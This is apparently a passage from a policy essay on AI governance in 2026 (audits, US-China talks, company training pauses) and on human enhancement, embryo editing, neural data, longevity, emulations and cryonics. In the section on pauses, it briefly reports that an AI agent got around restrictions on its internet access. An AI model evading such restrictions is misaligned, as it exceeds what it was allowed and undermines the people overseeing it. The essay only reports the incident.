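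This would be real progress on checking what companies do. But according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the companies stressed that standards for such audits still need developing, and they will coordinate through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Each company will therefore hire an auditor before anyone has agreed what the auditor should look for. None of the announced milestones requires a company to tell the government how much of its research is done by AI, or to stop if an auditor finds a serious fault.

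### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American name for these talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses the term "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The name therefore does not mean that they focus on machines far beyond human ability.

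The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave 27 November as the date of their next session. Shared testing methods could later help them verify limits on dangerous abilities, which two countries cannot do unless they measure those abilities in the same way.

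According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise. An unwritten promise that doesn't define "involved" would be very hard to verify, since even a commander who approves each machine recommendation within two seconds is involved in some sense.

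Neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. It also describes China's opposition to new American rules, issued three days before the meeting, that restrict remote access to advanced chips. The incident channel is still useful because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The governments would have to report bad news quickly, though, and a government may not want to tell its main rival that it has lost control of something.

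### The pauses of 2026

The only actual slowdowns so far have been ones that companies imposed on themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

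These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work at short notice despite competition, which some people had doubted. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop during an intelligence explosion, because each followed an embarrassing failure that the company had strong reasons of its own to fix, and a short delay was unlikely to lose it the lead. A company would have much less reason to pause if its system seemed to work perfectly and made research ten times as fast. In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

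## Preparing for enhanced, longer-lived and emulated people

Almost nobody wants engineered pandemics or rogue AI, but people disagree about whether enhancing humans would be harmful. Those who think it would be will want governments to prevent it, while those who welcome it will want governments to make it safe and widely available.

### Would enhancement be good?

In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argued that equal rights rest on a belief in a shared human essence that matters more than differences in intelligence or beauty. He asked what rights people who modified that essence would claim over those left behind, especially in poor countries. He also argued that our good and bad traits depend on each other, so nobody can foresee how changing one would affect the others. For example, he thought people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

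Bostrom (2004), in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, objected that a visitor from space with consciousness and moral agency would deserve rights despite having no human essence. If "essence" means the capacity for moral agency, a better memory or a longer life would not remove it. This is a good answer about what people would deserve, but it doesn't show that enhanced people would keep treating everyone else as equals. The risk that they won't depends on how large the differences become, and a few IQ points from embryo selection are small compared with the differences that already exist between people.

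The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned about the designed child. Rorty (2004), in *Habermas on the Human Future*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral agents choose their own lives and treat one another as equals.
2. Parents who select a child's traits build their expectations into the child's genes. A teenager can argue with an upbringing but not with a genome.
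3. The child may therefore find it hard to feel like the author of its own life, or its parents' equal.

Habermas would allow genetic treatment of very serious diseases, because we can presume the child would consent. His argument against enhancement is strongest for traits that suit one career. A boy whose parents made him seven feet tall for basketball has grounds to complain. The argument is weaker against improving memory, because a better memory is useful in almost any life.

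Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, rejects the argument that genetic enhancement violates a child's autonomy, since no child chooses its genes anyway. He objects instead to the parents' "drive to mastery". He argues that parents who accept children as gifts learn humility, and that people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share with the less lucky. He compares this to health insurance, where people share costs because nobody knows who will fall ill. If genetic tests revealed who would, the healthy would leave and premiums would rise sharply. But the comparison holds only if parents have near-complete control over traits, and embryo selection leaves most of the differences between siblings to chance.

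### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition comes from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things already are. In a Californian survey that they cite, 60 per cent of electricity customers with reliable service chose to keep it. Among customers with much less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep theirs. Bostrom and Ord's test for this bias works as follows when applied to intelligence:

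1. A critic believes that safely raising human intelligence would make the world worse.
2. We ask whether lowering it would make the world better. Most critics say no.
3. The critic is then claiming that the present level beats anything slightly higher or lower. Few possible levels have this property, so the critic should explain why ours does.

One reason to think the current level of human intelligence is best is that evolution produced it. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution selected for reproduction, not well-being, and did so when food was scarce and nobody needed to read. Another reason is that change would be disruptive. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, for example, but they would do so only once and the benefits would last. To account for this disruption, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water dulls everyone's mind and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets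 it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to stop this. If the rise in intelligence is welcome in that case, it is hard to see why it would be unwelcome without the poison.

The test does not favour every enhancement. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Sandel may also pass it, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

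I think the best objection to the reversal test is in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015). Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo can be rational, because we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist even when we could replace them with something equally good or slightly better. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, but Job still has reason to regret the loss. For the same reason, a critic might oppose both higher and lower intelligence because either would damage an existing way of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since large benefits could outweigh the reason to preserve. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) also argues that the test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think.

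Bostrom and Ord say the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels of a trait is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test therefore supports modest improvements much better than the posthuman future many transhumanists want. It also assumes the method is medically safe, and heritable editing is not safe.

### Embryo selection and heritable editing

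Countries differ more over choosing embryos than over editing them.

| Country | Choosing among embryos | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal limit on which traits parents select | Congress bars the drug regulator from considering trials |
| United Kingdom | Legal for serious inherited conditions, illegal for intelligence | Illegal |
| Germany | Legal only for grave hereditary disease or a likely stillbirth or miscarriage, with an ethics committee's approval | Illegal |
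| China | Legal for medical reasons | A crime since 2021, with up to seven years in prison |

The American bar on embryo editing could lapse, because Congress has to renew it in each year's budget. British limits on embryo selection also have a loophole. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data, which an American company could then score.

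In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that the tools are unsafe, regulation is inadequate, and there is no ethical consensus. The organisations want stronger legal bans, no funding or academic rewards for unauthorised work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that their statement has no legal force. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) says the organisations repeated their call that November, after news reports about companies trying to normalise the technology. In June 2026, ISCT listed a news report that a newer editing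 method had fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others.

The organisations represent companies that sell treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business. Their safety argument is nevertheless strong. The proposal's weakness is its fixed term, because ten years may be too short to make editing safe or longer than necessary. Governments could instead set conditions for ending the moratorium, such as an agreed error rate in embryos and a plan to follow the children into adulthood. Enforcement would still be difficult. He Jiankui spent three years in prison, and *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since resumed gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support.

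Bostrom and Ord respond to worries about unequal access by asking whether it would have been better to teach nobody to read while only elites had schools. They suggest offering enhancements through public health care at an affordable price. Sandel agrees that subsidies could fix the unfairness, though not his main objection. Subsidising the genetic test alone would do little, because couples also have to pay for fertility treatment, which often costs more than $15,000 a cycle. In 2025 the American company Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo for the test, or $25,000 for ten. Funding fertility treatment for people who need it and making companies prove their predictions on siblings before advertising them would be worthwhile even if embryo selection never gets much better.

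### Brain implants and neural data

A speech implant reads brain activity, so its user needs assurance that it will not reveal private thoughts. In 2025 a Stanford team decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. As a safeguard, the team made the system start decoding only after the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

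Legal protection for neural data is uneven. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Several American states now treat neural data as sensitive, but they define it differently. California covers signals from nerves anywhere in the body, while Connecticut covers only the brain and spinal cord, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado's law applies only if someone uses the data to identify a person, so it doesn't cover a company that already knows a customer's name and wants to learn her mood.

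UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. Governments do not have to follow it, but it gives them a common starting point for laws. Rules on neural data are worth having even if people are never enhanced, because companies already sell headsets that record brain activity.

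Patients also need protection if the company that makes their implant fails. More than 350 people had retinal implants from Second Sight when it stopped supporting the devices around 2020, and some lost their artificial vision when a part broke. An Australian woman with epilepsy offered to remortgage her house to keep an implant that warned her of seizures, but she had to give it up after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money.

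Regulators could require implant makers to deposit their software and designs with a third party and to pay into a shared support fund. If supporting a patient costs $5,000 a year for ten years, and one maker in five fails at the start of that period, the fund would need about $10,000 per patient, a small addition to the price of brain surgery. These rules would already help the many people who have implants for deafness or Parkinson's disease.

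### Longer lives

The reversal test applies to lifespan too. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, but said it would not want to shorten lives from their current length. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should then explain why that length is about right.

The effect on pensions is easier to calculate. Suppose everyone works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85, with the same number born each year. Two workers then support each pensioner, and a pension of half the average wage costs 25 per cent of wages. If people die at 95 instead, retirement lasts 30 years and there are only 1.33 workers per pensioner. The government has three simple choices:

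| Response | Retirement age | Pension as share of wage | Cost as share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise contributions | 65 | 50 per cent | 37.5 per cent |
| Cut pensions | 65 | 33 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Work longer | 71 years 8 months | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

With the last choice, people work for two-thirds of the extra decade and still get over three more years of retirement. The Netherlands has adopted this ratio, raising its pension age by eight months for each extra year of life expectancy. Denmark's rule adds a full year, which in the example would mean retiring at 75. Linking the pension age to life expectancy is sensible even if lifespans rise slowly, because the pension age would then rise slowly too. But it works only if people in their late sixties are healthy enough to work, and many manual workers are not.

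Slower ageing would help by extending healthy years. In 2021 Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing it enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. An earlier study by Dana Goldman and colleagues valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion over fifty years, less than a tenth as much per year gained. The results depend heavily on how economists value a year of life and whose years they count. They mostly measure what longer, healthier lives are worth to people, not money a government can spend. Goldman and colleagues found that public spending would rise sharply unless the eligibility ages for pensions and public health insurance were raised.

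Longer careers could also keep the same people in power. If American Supreme Court judges joined at 50 and served until they died at 95 instead of 85, a seat would open every five years on average instead of every four. With fixed 18-year terms, a seat would open every two years however long judges lived.

### Rules for emulated people

Some questions about human emulations would be much harder to settle once companies owned them:

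- **Consent.** Scanning destroys the brain, so the person has to agree beforehand. The emulation may later disagree, and it cannot walk away from the computer that runs it. It would need a right to refuse work and to ask someone to switch it off.
- **Copying.** One person could make a million copies the night before an election. Copies could share one vote, but then each would have almost no say. The law would also have to decide which copy owes the original's debts.
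- **Ownership.** A company might own the computers and the scan data. If it also owned the emulation, it would own a slave. The original's property would already have gone to heirs, so the emulation might wake with nothing to live on.
- **Moral status.** Anders Sandberg has proposed assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. A mouse emulation would then get at least a mouse's protection.

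Sandberg's rule seems right to me because mistreating a conscious program could cause suffering in every copy, which is worse than wasting some resources by treating an unconscious one too kindly. Research ethics committees could adopt the rule for animal emulations now, with little effort.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson forecast that copying emulated people would push wages down to near subsistence, which for an emulation is roughly the cost of running it. If running one costs $2 an hour and its work sells for $40, each extra copy earns its owner $38 an hour, so owners keep making copies until competition brings the price of the work close to $2. Ordinary people could not live on that wage, though anyone who owned shares in the computers might become rich.

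The reasoning is sound if copying is cheap and unrestricted. A limit on copies or a minimum wage could keep pay higher, but work would tend to move to countries without such rules. AI seems likely to reach human ability before emulation does, and it could put the same pressure on wages earlier. Spreading ownership of capital more widely would help in both cases.

### What individuals can do

Some people have already signed contracts for brain preservation. Alcor, an American organisation, has charged at least $220,000 to preserve a whole body or $80,000 for the head alone. The Cryonics Institute has charged $28,000 for a body, not including a team to wait at the bedside. Many customers pay through life insurance.

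Success depends on several steps. Suppose a team has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, and the organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in each of the next hundred years. Suppose also that the brain has a 41 per cent chance of keeping enough information to decode some memories, which is the neuroscientists' median estimate, and that there is a 20 per cent chance, which is a guess, that anyone will be able and willing to revive the person. The overall chance is then about 2.5 per cent. If the organisation's yearly risk of failure is 2 per cent instead, the overall chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. One Californian cryonics society did fail in the 1970s, when it ran out of money and let nine bodies thaw.

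A buyer should ask how the organisation invests its long-term funds and who takes over if it closes. The contract could also say who may run an emulation, how many copies they may make, and when they must stop, though no court has yet had to enforce such terms.

Saving for a longer retirement is useful whatever happens. With a 2 per cent return after inflation, a retiree needs about $490,000 to spend $30,000 a year for 20 years, and about $670,000 to do so for 30. An annuity, which pays an income for life, transfers the financial risk of living unusually long to an insurer. The best-supported steps for health are ordinary ones, such as not smoking. Lifelong smokers die about ten years earlier than people who never smoked, and smokers who quit by 40 avoid most of that loss. No drug tested against ageing has yet been shown to lengthen people's lives by as much.
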